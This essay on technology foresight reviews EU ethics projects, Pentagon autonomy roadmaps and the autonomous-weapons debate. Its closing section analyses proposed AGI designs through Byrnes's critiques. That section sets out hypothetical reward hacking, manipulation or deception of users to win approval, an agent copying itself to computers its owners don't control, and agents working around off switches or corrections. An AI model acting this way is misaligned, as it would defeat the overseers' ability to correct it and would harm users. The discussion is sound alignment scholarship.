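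Other partners then judged the importance of the technologies from four angles: technology assessment, the values of European institutions, gender and law. They discussed the results at a workshop and combined them in one report. The legal team found that EU law barely addressed any of this. ETICA presented its advice in the European Parliament in March 2011. It recommended an "ethical impact assessment" for computing projects, modeled on environmental ones; an observatory to collect knowledge and warn early of issues that might need new laws; and a forum where companies, campaigners and the public could discuss the issues.

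ETICA was cautious about artificial intelligence, saying that the field had been through two "winters" because it had failed to meet exaggerated expectations, and that hype could distract people from its promising core. For ETICA's ethical evaluation, Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg compared the technologies with EU values, especially human dignity. They rated the likelihood of ethical trouble "high" for AI and affective computing, and "very high" for robotics, ambient intelligence, human-machine symbiosis and neuroelectronics. The Delft team noted that some issues scholars had raised about robotics and affective computing concerned technology beyond the immediate reach of research.

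### Language models as a test

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 11 years after ETICA finished and within its horizon. ETICA was therefore right to put AI on its list, a choice that was less obvious than it looks now because many people in 2010 still associated the field with broken promises. ETICA also correctly predicted that quantum computing would probably not mature within about ten years.

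The ranking was a poor guide to where attention would be needed. In 2024 the EU passed a long law specifically about AI, while neuroelectronics was still mostly confined to medicine. But Capurro and Nagenborg were ranking conflicts with human dignity, not numbers of users. ETICA also doubted the importance of cloud computing, reasonably suspecting that it was old ideas under a new name. Companies now train and run language models in the cloud, and most of the public could not use the models without it.

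ETICA also ran into trouble by assessing its 11 categories one at a time, though the project team knew that they overlapped. A chatbot that comforts a lonely user, for example, would come under both AI and affective computing, and it reaches that user through the cloud. Researchers in affective computing had worked a good deal on reading faces, voices and pulses, but language models learned to respond to people's moods from text alone. An issue that seemed to depend on better sensors could therefore arise without them.

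ETICA correctly predicted, in general terms, that privacy and intellectual property would cause more conflict, and both have done so with language models. But a warning about privacy applies to almost any computer, and it wouldn't have helped a policy maker in 2011 prepare for software that writes fluent falsehoods or imitates a living novelist. The Delft team could hardly have found those hazards in the scholarship of 2010.

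According to the ETICA project's website, many of its results went into a British research council's project on responsible research in computing. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires some organizations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain AI systems. This requirement resembles ETICA's ethical impact assessment, but the idea had many other supporters by then, so the resemblance doesn't show that ETICA was the source.

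### What funding documents leave out

Both projects studied computing mainly through institutions that give or receive public money, but much of what shaped the next 15 years came from elsewhere. Apple developed the iPhone without asking the Commission for a grant. Researchers at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and companies paid for most of the later scaling. ETICA's assumption that future technologies are already in laboratories may well be true, but in computing many of those laboratories belong to companies that don't publish their plans.

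Funders also repeat one another's hopes in their documents. ISTAG proposed ambient intelligence in 1999, and the Commission wrote it into its programs. ETICA found ambient intelligence in government and funding documents ten years later, partly because those documents repeated the earlier proposal. A count of how often a technology appears in such documents therefore reflects its popularity with officials as much as its chances of success. Vision assessors would treat that popularity as a finding in its own right, but ETICA was trying to forecast which technologies would emerge.

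The problem is smaller where the funder is also the customer, as with US military solicitations, because the agency intends to use the system it describes. The Commission, by contrast, mostly funds research that it hopes others will turn into products.

### Later versions of the method

Philip Brey, a Dutch philosopher of technology, published a method called anticipatory technology ethics in 2012. It analyzes a technology at three levels: the technology in general, the devices and procedures people build with it, and the uses they make of those devices. Problems at the general level will arise almost anywhere the technology is used, while problems with a particular use may never occur if nobody adopts that use. Brey also wanted assessors to consult forecasts and experts, and to check each technology against a list of moral values, which could reveal issues no scholar had yet written about.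 SIENNA (2021), a later EU project he led, expanded the method to seven steps, four of which concern what is under discussion and why, before any ethical analysis begins.

*Enhancement of ethical frameworks and outline of detailed ethics framework* (2023), from another EU project, TechEthos, lists gaps in Brey's method and proposes a matrix to fill them. The project worked on neurotechnology, climate engineering and "digital extended reality". Its draft ethics report came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. The report covered natural language processing, the field that includes language models, but oddly treated it as a branch of extended reality (ALLEA, *New Report Explores the Ethics of Digital eXtended Reality*).

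Official reports still use fictional stories. *TechSonar 2025* (2024), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), opens its discussion of each AI trend with one.

*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) proposes choosing ethics methods according to how mature a technology is. It matches "ethics readiness levels" to the technology readiness levels that engineers use to describe how close an invention is to working in practice. At low levels, nobody knows what the technology will do, so ethicists should mostly rely on vision assessment and similar methods. They can say more about consequences as the technology matures and its effects become clearer. On this view, SWAMI could reasonably write detailed stories about data brokers, which already existed, but a detailed story about daily life with quantum computers would be premature.

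The scheme would save ethicists much wasted speculation, but it has two weaknesses. First, a general-purpose model doesn't have a single level of readiness, because the same software may be ready for drafting letters but untried for treating patients. It can also move from one use to another in a few weeks. Second, some harms are too large to leave until the evidence is good. De Jong accepts that unlikely events may deserve attention if their effects would be vast. Her example of a risk that flexible design cannot remove is a quantum computer that breaks existing encryption.

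### Deriving a scenario from a 2025 funding call

In its 2025 research program, the Commission invited proposals on generative AI for virtual worlds, in a call whose title included the phrase "hyper personalised and immersive experience". An assessor could combine the steps of ETICA and SWAMI by writing a story that starts from that phrase and marking each point where the story goes beyond it.

| Step | Result | What the assessor adds |
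|---|---|---|
| Capability | Software creates virtual surroundings and adapts them to each person | Very little, since adapting to a person requires data about that person |
| User | A trainee forklift driver, Inês | A guess about who will use it |
| Setting | Her employer's training room, with headsets that track eyes and hands | A guess about the equipment and the buyer |
| Story | The software notices that her hands shake and gives her a low score for steadiness. Her employer sees the score and promotes someone else. The shaking is a side effect of medicine. | Guesses that the supplier calculates such a score, that the employer receives it, and that managers trust it |

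The technology check is easy to pass. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues at Berkeley showed that they could identify one user among more than 50,000, with 94% accuracy, from 100 seconds of head and hand movements in a virtual reality game. Walmart provides evidence for the reality check. It ordered 17,000 headsets for staff training in 2018, and a year later the *Washington Post* reported that it was using a virtual reality test to help choose middle managers. The guesses about the user and the setting are therefore modest. The steadiness score has less support, and Inês's employer might never ask for it.

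The EU's AI law bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not cover steadiness, because it is not an emotion. Other parts of the law cover software that evaluates employees, but they apply to finished products and largely exempt research. The funder therefore has more influence than the regulator until there is a product.

Marking the guesses also shows which hazards depend on them. If the employer never sees a score, Inês keeps her chance of promotion, but the supplier may still hold a record of movements that could identify her. That hazard depends only on the headset and the personal data, so it would remain if she were a patient or a teenager playing a game. Nordmann complained that ethicists forget the "if" at the start of their stories, and a table like this reminds readers of it.

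The safeguards follow the same order. The Commission could ask every applicant to process movement data on the headset and delete it after each session, because almost any version of the product would need that protection. A ban on using training scores in promotions would make sense only for projects aimed at employers, so the Commission could wait to impose it until an applicant proposed such a project.

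## Autonomous weapons in Pentagon roadmaps and funding calls

Unlike the European Commission, the US Department of Defense is usually the intended customer for the research it funds. Since the early 2000s it has published long-term roadmaps for drones, ground robots and robotic vessels, which it calls unmanned systems. Critics drew on these roadmaps to argue against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

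### What the roadmaps promised

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* combined earlier plans for air, land and sea systems. Most of its priorities were modest. Commanders' top priority for unmanned systems was reconnaissance, but they also wanted them for identifying targets, clearing mines and detecting chemical or nuclear hazards. One of the department's six goals was to standardize the controls on armed systems.

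In a 2009 plan that ran to 2047, the Air Force expected people to move from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they watch and step in if necessary. It added that machines could make lethal decisions only if political and military leaders first settled the legal and ethical questions.

Critics found their best material in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011). The department wanted manned and unmanned forces to work together while "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in the unmanned forces. The roadmap defined four levels of autonomy, ranging from a person making every decision to the machine receiving a goal and working out the tasks itself.

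The department gave practical reasons for moving up these levels. The Air Force needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock, and it could not go on adding people. Autonomous machines could also react faster and keep working when an enemy jammed their radio links.

The department was more cautious about weapons. It wrote that people would decide when to use force, and against which individual targets, "for the foreseeable future". But it also included a story set in the 2030s in which an unmanned aircraft with permission to operate autonomously shoots down a hostile drone off the coast of Africa. The story doesn't strictly contradict the department's statement, because the drone has nobody aboard, and the department said that such stories were not requirements. It also warned that software that is very good at specific problems "may fail, and fail badly" in situations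 its programmers had not planned for.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, was less keen on replacing people. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012) described the main value of autonomy as extending what people could do.

### From a plan to a weapon

The philosopher Robert Sparrow began his 2007 article "Killer Robots" with Future Combat Systems, a US Army program that, as he described it, aimed to have a robot army ready by 2012. He asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that the programmer cannot predict what such a machine will do, the commander does not choose its targets, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that someone must be answerable for each death in a just war, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

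A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable still makes a choice, and a law could hold the commander responsible for the result. Sparrow thought this would become less fair as machines became more independent. The Pentagon canceled Future Combat Systems in 2009, so the 2012 date was unreliable. The cancellation did not weaken the argument, which applies to any weapon with that much autonomy.

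Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, relied more on the roadmaps. In a 2010 article he wrote that the roadmaps of most US forces had included plans to automate killing since 2004, in stages from a person in the loop to full autonomy. He argued that robots could not tell civilians from combatants because their sensors were too crude and the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code.

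Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, published "Losing Humanity" with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2012. "Losing Humanity" drew on the roadmaps and on examples of existing weapons, such as a gun that defends American ships by automatically shooting at incoming missiles. It also cited experts who thought that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away. It argued that these weapons could not reliably obey the laws of war and would make it easier to start wars, and it called for a ban before anyone built them. Human Rights Watch (2014) later wrote that the weapons "do not yet exist", but that early versions and military planning documents showed that technology was moving rapidly toward them.

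| Critic | Started from | Had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | An Army program due by 2012 | Vehicles without crews would become weapons that choose their own targets |
| Sharkey | Roadmaps that reduced human control in stages | The stages would continue to lethal decisions before machines could recognize civilians |
| Human Rights Watch | Roadmaps, automatic defenses and expert forecasts | Defensive systems would lead to offensive ones, and promises of human control would not last |

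The roadmaps showed that the Pentagon wanted to reduce human control in general. They did not show that it would reduce human control over killing people, that engineers could make the weapons work, or that commanders would trust them. The 2011 roadmap was evidence against the critics on the first point, at least for the near term.

The department's reasons for pursuing autonomy supported the critics' argument better than its vision did. A shortage of pilots, the need for speed and the danger of jamming all apply to armed drones as much as to unarmed ones. If an enemy can cut the link between a drone and its operator, a military that insists on human approval cannot use the drone. An assessor could therefore expect a war with heavy jamming to create pressure to drop the promise of human control, but could not predict when such a war would come.

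### Reading funding calls as forecasts

Roadmaps describe what senior officials want over decades, while funding calls show what their agencies want researchers to work on next. Lucy Suchman, who criticized DARPA's Strategic Computing plan in 1985, returned to the subject almost 40 years later with two computer scientists in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). They started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website. They kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then only the PDF documents, which left 7,187 from 2007 to 2023.

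They built a searchable database, used software to find calls that recurred each year under nearly the same title, and sorted passages into 40 topics. They then chose calls to read closely. Their aim was to suggest lines of inquiry, and they did not count how often each pattern occurred, so their examples show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

Many of the calls were for "basic research", which the department defines as the pursuit of knowledge without specific applications in mind. Officials often named applications anyway. In a 2024 call for "blue sky" research fellowships, they required the work to relate to long-term national security needs and mentioned connecting soldiers' brains to AI systems. In another call, for historically Black colleges, they asked for research on laser sensing that could help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the "basic research"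 label lets researchers avoid thinking about how the military might use their work. An assessor who searched only "applied" calls would miss some of the clearest statements of military purpose.

Widder and colleagues describe a "one small problem" pattern, in which officials praise a technique, add that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix that. Both progress and failure can therefore justify another grant. In a 2021 funding call, for example, officials praised the "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, but noted that nobody knew whether it would work on practical problems.

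This pattern does not prove bad faith. A funder of cancer research also has to say that the field is promising and that problems remain, because nobody pays for work that is hopeless or finished. Widder and colleagues do not compare military calls with civilian ones, which might follow the pattern just as often. The pattern still makes calls unreliable as forecasts, since their writers have a reason to describe success as close whether or not it is.

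One way around this is to compare calls over time. In 2010, DARPA wanted a camera that could recognize what people were doing, report it by text message and predict what they would do next. In 2022, it asked for software that would learn to interpret images and video with help from a human analyst. Together, the calls suggest that DARPA had kept its goal, had found the problem hard, and now expected a person to take part. Someone who had read the 2010 call as a forecast might have expected the camera within a few years.

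Predictions and other claims in funding calls also need separate evidence, because their wording does not show which ones are reliable. In 2021, officials wrote that "in 10 years, many cyber tasks will be carried out by autonomous systems", and gave no source. That prediction has held up well, since AI agents already do many such tasks. But a 2020 call cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads" when such cars were still in limited trials.

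Funding calls are still enough for deriving a scenario, as with the Commission's call on virtual worlds, because a scenario does not need a date. Procurement budgets are a better guide to what will enter service soon. The 2011 roadmap listed $36.4 billion for unmanned systems over five years, with more than half of it for buying equipment and about 85% of it for aircraft. A reader of that budget would have expected many more drones of the remotely controlled kinds the military already had.

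### How well military forecasts have done

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory tested how accurate long-range forecasts of military technology are. They gathered 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for the year 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast was entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had tested and qualified the system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally.

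The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. This fits an older study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found that about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were right, but fewer than half of the others were.

These impressive numbers depend on how Kott and Perconti chose and edited the forecasts. They left out statements that were too vague to score and publications that gave no clear date. They also removed conditions, so that "X is possible by 2020 if research succeeds" became "X will be available by 2020". This makes the test stricter than the forecasters intended, but it also means readers cannot tell from the scores whether the forecasters knew which predictions were doubtful. Some forecasts were easy, such as that a drone would carry a laser to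 mark targets. The Air Force had already fitted such lasers to Predator drones in 1999.

Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast, which they call a profound limitation. Forecasters might name 80 technologies, of which 60 arrive, while another 60 arrive that nobody named. Their forecasts would be 75% accurate, but a planner who relied on them would miss half of the technologies that arrived.

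Other methods give much lower figures. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. To succeed in that study, a forecast had to be close to the year the event happened, which for a 20-year forecast meant within six years on either side. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline, so a forecast could still score 1 if the technology arrived many years early.

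The results give some support to the critics' assumption that engineers would make autonomous weapons work, because recognizing targets depends mainly on sensing and computing. They provide little evidence about whether armies would adopt the weapons. Kott and Perconti deliberately left adoption out because it depends on politics and on which wars occur.

### Human judgment on paper and in combat

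The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, on November 21, 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch released "Losing Humanity", which was too soon for the report to have caused it. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

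In a fact sheet that Gizmodo quoted, Human Rights Watch described the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as a mandate to keep humans in the loop for lethal decisions for up to ten years. That description overstated the directive's limits, because the directive does not define the "appropriate" human judgment it requires, and officials may approve an autonomous weapon after reviewing it. A revision in January 2023 kept the standard and the reviews, and added requirements for weapons that use AI. The department can rewrite the policy without asking anyone else, which makes it easy to correct but also means it offers little protection if a future department wants fewer limits.

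Recent wars have brought weapons closer to what the critics described. In 2021, a panel of UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack. In Ukraine, heavy jamming led both sides to develop drones that can finish an attack alone. Typically, the operator picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch if the signal fails. The 2011 roadmap had listed jamming as a reason for autonomy, so its reasons were a better guide to this development than its promise about human control.

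According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances, but not on a wide scale. The 20 to 30 years that experts gave in 2012 would end between 2032 and 2042, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Judging it will also require a definition of a fully autonomous weapon. By some definitions, one was already in service by the 1990s: Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them.

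The critics paid less attention to software that recommends targets to people. In 2024, Israeli journalists reported that the army had used such a system, called Lavender, to mark thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army disputed the account and said the system was only a database for analysts. A weapon that fires on a person's order is not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, however brief that person's review. But a 20-second check may involve almost no judgment, which was Human Rights Watch's concern.

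Sharkey's technical argument has weakened since 2010, because AI can now describe a complicated scene in detail. But it still has some force, since whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender can depend on his intentions, which a camera may not show.

### The case against an early ban

Defenders of autonomous weapons replied that a ban would also block weapons that could spare civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that a robot need not fire out of fear or anger, and can hold its fire when uncertain because it does not have to protect itself. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman added that autonomy would arrive in small steps, many of them improvements in accuracy, and that nobody in 2012 could tell which steps a ban should forbid. An expert interviewed by AFCEA, a military communications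 association, also thought that unmanned systems could be more accurate and reduce collateral damage, but he worried that they would tempt the country to fight where it would not send soldiers.

Arkin's robot was as hypothetical as the one Human Rights Watch feared, so his argument depended on the same three assumptions about purpose, feasibility and adoption. The point about small steps is stronger, and Ukraine illustrates it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that guidance over the last stretch of flight could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A broadly worded ban might have prevented that gain, but a ban limited to weapons that choose their own targets would not have, because a person still picks the target.

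A higher hit rate also does not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths. It helps civilians if the operator has chosen a military target and a miss would have landed among houses, but it harms them if the operator has chosen badly or if better drones lead an army to attack more often. There is no good comparison available of civilian deaths with and without such guidance, so the defenders' main claim remains unproven.

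### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The clearest effect of the critics' assessment was how quickly the campaign for a ban got governments to discuss a weapon that its opponents said did not exist. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, an international coalition began the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and a UN expert, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria the next month. In November, the 117 countries then party to the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014.

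Limits on the weapons came much more slowly. In 2019 the countries adopted 11 nonbinding guiding principles. Before their conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating rules against machines that kill without human control. On November 21 the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. ABC News reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

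Collingridge's dilemma suggests that early control should be easy. The warning about autonomous weapons came early, but control was slow even when few armies depended on them, so entrenchment cannot explain the initial delay. A better explanation is that the countries whose consent mattered most also wanted to develop the weapons. Entrenchment has probably begun to matter since then, because an army that relies on drones under constant jamming would be at a serious disadvantage if it gave up autonomy.

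The consensus rule is also only part of the explanation, because in 1995 countries used the same convention to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made regular use of them. That ban covered one narrow kind of weapon and left militaries free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Autonomy is harder to ban because it is a function that engineers can add to many weapons. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

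A narrower rule would be closer to the laser ban. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. Autonomous missile defenses and drones that attack only radars could remain legal. Inspectors would still have trouble checking the software, but soldiers and courts would have a clearer standard for judging what a weapon did.

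## Published designs for general AI that nobody has built

The Pentagon's roadmaps described what its machines should do but gave little detail about how they would make decisions. Some AI researchers have published design papers that focus on this decision-making.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looked for flaws in two such papers by reasoning from the designs, much as Parnas had reasoned from the requirements of missile defense. In 2022 Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, published a design for a machine that would learn and plan as animals do. In 2025 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described agents that would surpass people by learning from their own experience. Byrnes thinks both papers may be largely right about how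 powerful AI will work, but he sees no good reason in either to expect that people could control it.

### LeCun's design

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) starts from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while automated systems need huge numbers of trials and are still less reliable. LeCun thinks people learn so quickly because they have a world model, an internal model of how things behave. For example, a new driver who has never skidded can still foresee what will happen if the car takes a bend too fast.

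LeCun's machine would work in a similar way. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts what would follow, and a cost module gives better predicted states lower scores. The actor revises the sequence until the total cost is low, carries out the first action, and starts again with new observations. A short-term memory stores the results, and a "configurator" sets up the other modules for each task.

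The cost module therefore determines what the machine tries to do. LeCun defines the cost of a state *s* as

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s).

IC, the intrinsic cost, measures the machine's immediate "discomfort". Each of its terms is a built-in drive, such as avoiding damage, keeping the battery charged or receiving praise, and the weights *u* set how much each drive counts. TC is a trainable "critic" that predicts future intrinsic costs, so the machine doesn't have to simulate every plan to the end.

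LeCun argued that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the terms of the intrinsic cost, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He wrote little else about safety in 2022 but made larger claims later. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023) reports a talk at MIT in which he said that his approach would make AI safe and steerable. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he wrote that designers should hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

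The 2022 design is looser. A guardrail in it is one more cost in a sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If running a red light adds 50 to the cost and arriving late adds 60, the machine runs the light. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), an earlier summary, likewise treats breaking a hard-coded constraint as a kind of discomfort. The configurator also sets the weights in the sum, so it could give a guardrail very little weight without altering it. LeCun saw part of this problem and warned against complex adjustment of the fixed terms, but he called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal.

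Routine actions raise a further problem because the machine would choose them without the world model or the cost, using a policy that imitates its earlier plans. The policy would probably respect the guardrails most of the time, but nothing would check each action beforehand. Engineers could repair these faults, for example by rejecting every plan that breaks a rule, whatever its other merits, but they would still have to write the rules.

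### Byrnes on the fixed cost

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) examined what engineers might put in the intrinsic cost, what a capable machine would do to reduce it, and whether anything in LeCun’s paper would prevent a bad result.

Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun lists as possible drives. A machine that acts to keep its battery full has a reason to secure its own power supply if it can predict that its owners may not recharge it. A machine that acts to avoid damage has a reason to get out of reach of people who might damage it, and a curious machine has a reason to escape dull work. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't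 fetch the coffee when you're dead".

Byrnes doubts that removing the three drives would solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He also doesn't think treating the machine well would be enough. Kindness works on most people because they already care about others to some extent, but engineers would have to build that concern into a machine.

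LeCun proposes built-in drives that reward the machine for praise, human company and human joy, but he describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes had to guess at the details, and he invited LeCun to correct him. In Byrnes's version, paid workers watch video from a robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone is praising the robot. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the scores, freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

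### A reward for approval

Suppose a household robot has such a network and earns points for praise. Its choices for a ten-hour day might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Plan | What the network detects | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Do the housework well | One hour of warm praise, scored 8 | 8 |
| Keep asking for compliments | Five hours of polite praise, scored 6 | 30 |
| Play its own camera a film of people praising it | Ten hours of perfect praise, scored 10 | 100 |

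The robot plays the film. Byrnes has a similar example, in which a machine edits films of happy people until it finds textures that give it an unusually high score. This could become harmful when somebody wants to turn the film off, because that would lower the machine's score.

The programmers could deduct points for watching screens, but then the robot's best plan would be to ask for compliments. If they penalize that too, the robot may discover that it can also get praise by frightening people. Each penalty rules out one bad plan, but the robot can still find another.

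A more capable robot would find more of these plans. Suppose the network wrongly gives a top score to 1 plan in 1,000, at random. A robot that compares 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a mistake. A robot that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find at least one, and it will tend to choose that plan because it looks best. The critic can also make mistakes, since it has to estimate how well new kinds of plans would turn out. It can learn from a bad estimate afterward, but that may be too late if the plan was to copy the robot's software onto computers that its owners don't control.

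Making the cost permanent stops the robot from retraining the network to favor films even more, but it preserves every mistake the network makes. In Collingridge's terms, LeCun traded some correctability for stability. Engineers could still install a better network in the next version if the existing robot did not stop them.

One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module would receive the machine's own representation of the situation rather than raw video, and that this representation might distinguish a film from a real person. Byrnes agreed that this could help but saw two new difficulties. The workers would have to score internal representations that they may not be able to interpret. The world model would also keep changing those representations as it learned, while the network reading them stayed the same. The second difficulty follows from the design itself and doesn't depend on Byrnes's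 guesses.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests changes to the architecture that might fix the problems Byrnes found. In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader proposed slowing the world model's learning so that people and safety checks could keep up, perhaps so much that its more abstract levels would change little over any five years. That would make mistakes easier to catch but sacrifice much of the quick learning that LeCun wanted.

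### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents whose reward keeps changing. The agents would learn continuously over months or years and take their rewards from measurable events in the world. A health assistant's reward might depend on its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. Silver and Sutton argue that AI trained on human writing and ratings will hit a ceiling, because raters cannot recognize a strategy that is better than the ones they understand.

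Silver and Sutton recognized that pursuing a single measurement would make a poor general assistant. They therefore suggested a neural network that chooses measurements and combines them into a reward suited to the user's goal. User feedback, such as a report of satisfaction, would adjust the network. They call this bi-level optimization, because the system improves user feedback at the upper level and measurements such as heart rate at the lower level. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the network could change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They added that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

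*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives examples of how agents could earn reward in unintended ways. If a health assistant's reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the assistant can earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts steps the user actually takes, a powerful agent could earn more by forcing the user to exercise. An agent with five years to improve its user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, or acquire money and computing power in case they proved useful.

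Byrnes argues that user feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can influence the feedback too. It could please the user, or it could deceive, pressure or drug the user into reporting satisfaction. He pictures the upper level as a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" that adjust the importance of, say, 100 measurements. If every combination rewards dangerous behavior, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

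Byrnes's use of "every" makes his claim a strong one, and he supports it with examples and a challenge to write down a reward he can't defeat. Many combinations would be fine for a weak agent, because the user would notice the paint shaker, press "bad" and get a better assistant. Byrnes accepts that this cycle of training, watching and correcting works well today, and he expects it to keep working for some time. It would fail once an agent could foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding the bad behavior. Silver and Sutton rely on people being able to correct the agent, but on Byrnes's argument people would lose that ability when they most needed it.

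Silver and Sutton list some of the risks themselves. Agents that work alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They also see benefits. An agent that adapts could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behavior, or learn to work around broken hardware. The second ability is also a danger, because an agent pursuing a reward could learn to work around an off switch in the same way.

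In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton expect the physical world to slow AI's self-improvement, since a drug trial takes time even if an AI designed the drug. This limit applies much less to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check results quickly. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which they cite as an example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more.

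A designer could reward the agent only for results within the next hour, which would give it less reason to seize resources or prepare for a correction far in the future. But Silver and Sutton propose agents that pursue long-term goals, so this limit would make the agent safer by removing much of its purpose. Byrnes thinks general AI will probably need long-term goals, and he regrets it.

### Is a sketch enough to judge?

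LeCun wrote on Twitter in 2023 that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, would prove manageable, but that the question was speculation until someone had a design for human-level AI. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares AI safety to aircraft safety, which comes from careful engineering and regulation. On this view, a critic of a sketch is objecting that it lacks work nobody has reached yet. Silver was more cautious, saying on a podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Sutton said in a talk that the AIs people fear "don't even exist yet."

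Byrnes replies that this doesn't stop Sutton from predicting what such agents will be able to do. If a sketch is detailed enough to support a claim of superhuman ability, people can reasonably use it to work out what the agent would pursue. He also anticipates the objection that LeCun's paper treats every part briefly. He argues that someone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species should not put off the question of whether it would care about people along with the other details. Otherwise, researchers might learn to build a powerful machine before they knew how to make it safe.

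The comparison with aircraft supports LeCun's argument less than it seems to. Engineers can define a safe flight, test a full-size aircraft and learn from each crash, whereas the robot's designers would struggle to define approval, and their tests would be misleading if the agent concealed its faults. But LeCun is right that the paper is too vague to support a prediction of disaster. Byrnes shows that LeCun, Silver and Sutton haven't justified their confidence. It would be harder to show that no engineer could justify it.

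Some of his conclusions would apply to almost any machine that fits the two descriptions, while others depend on choices the designers left open.

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A good score doesn't prove that the agent did what people wanted | Holds for any agent that ranks plans by an imperfect measure |
| A better planner finds more of the measure's mistakes | Holds unless something limits the search or checks the plans independently |
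| The agent tries to avoid correction | How far ahead it plans, whether it can foresee the correction, and what it can do about it |
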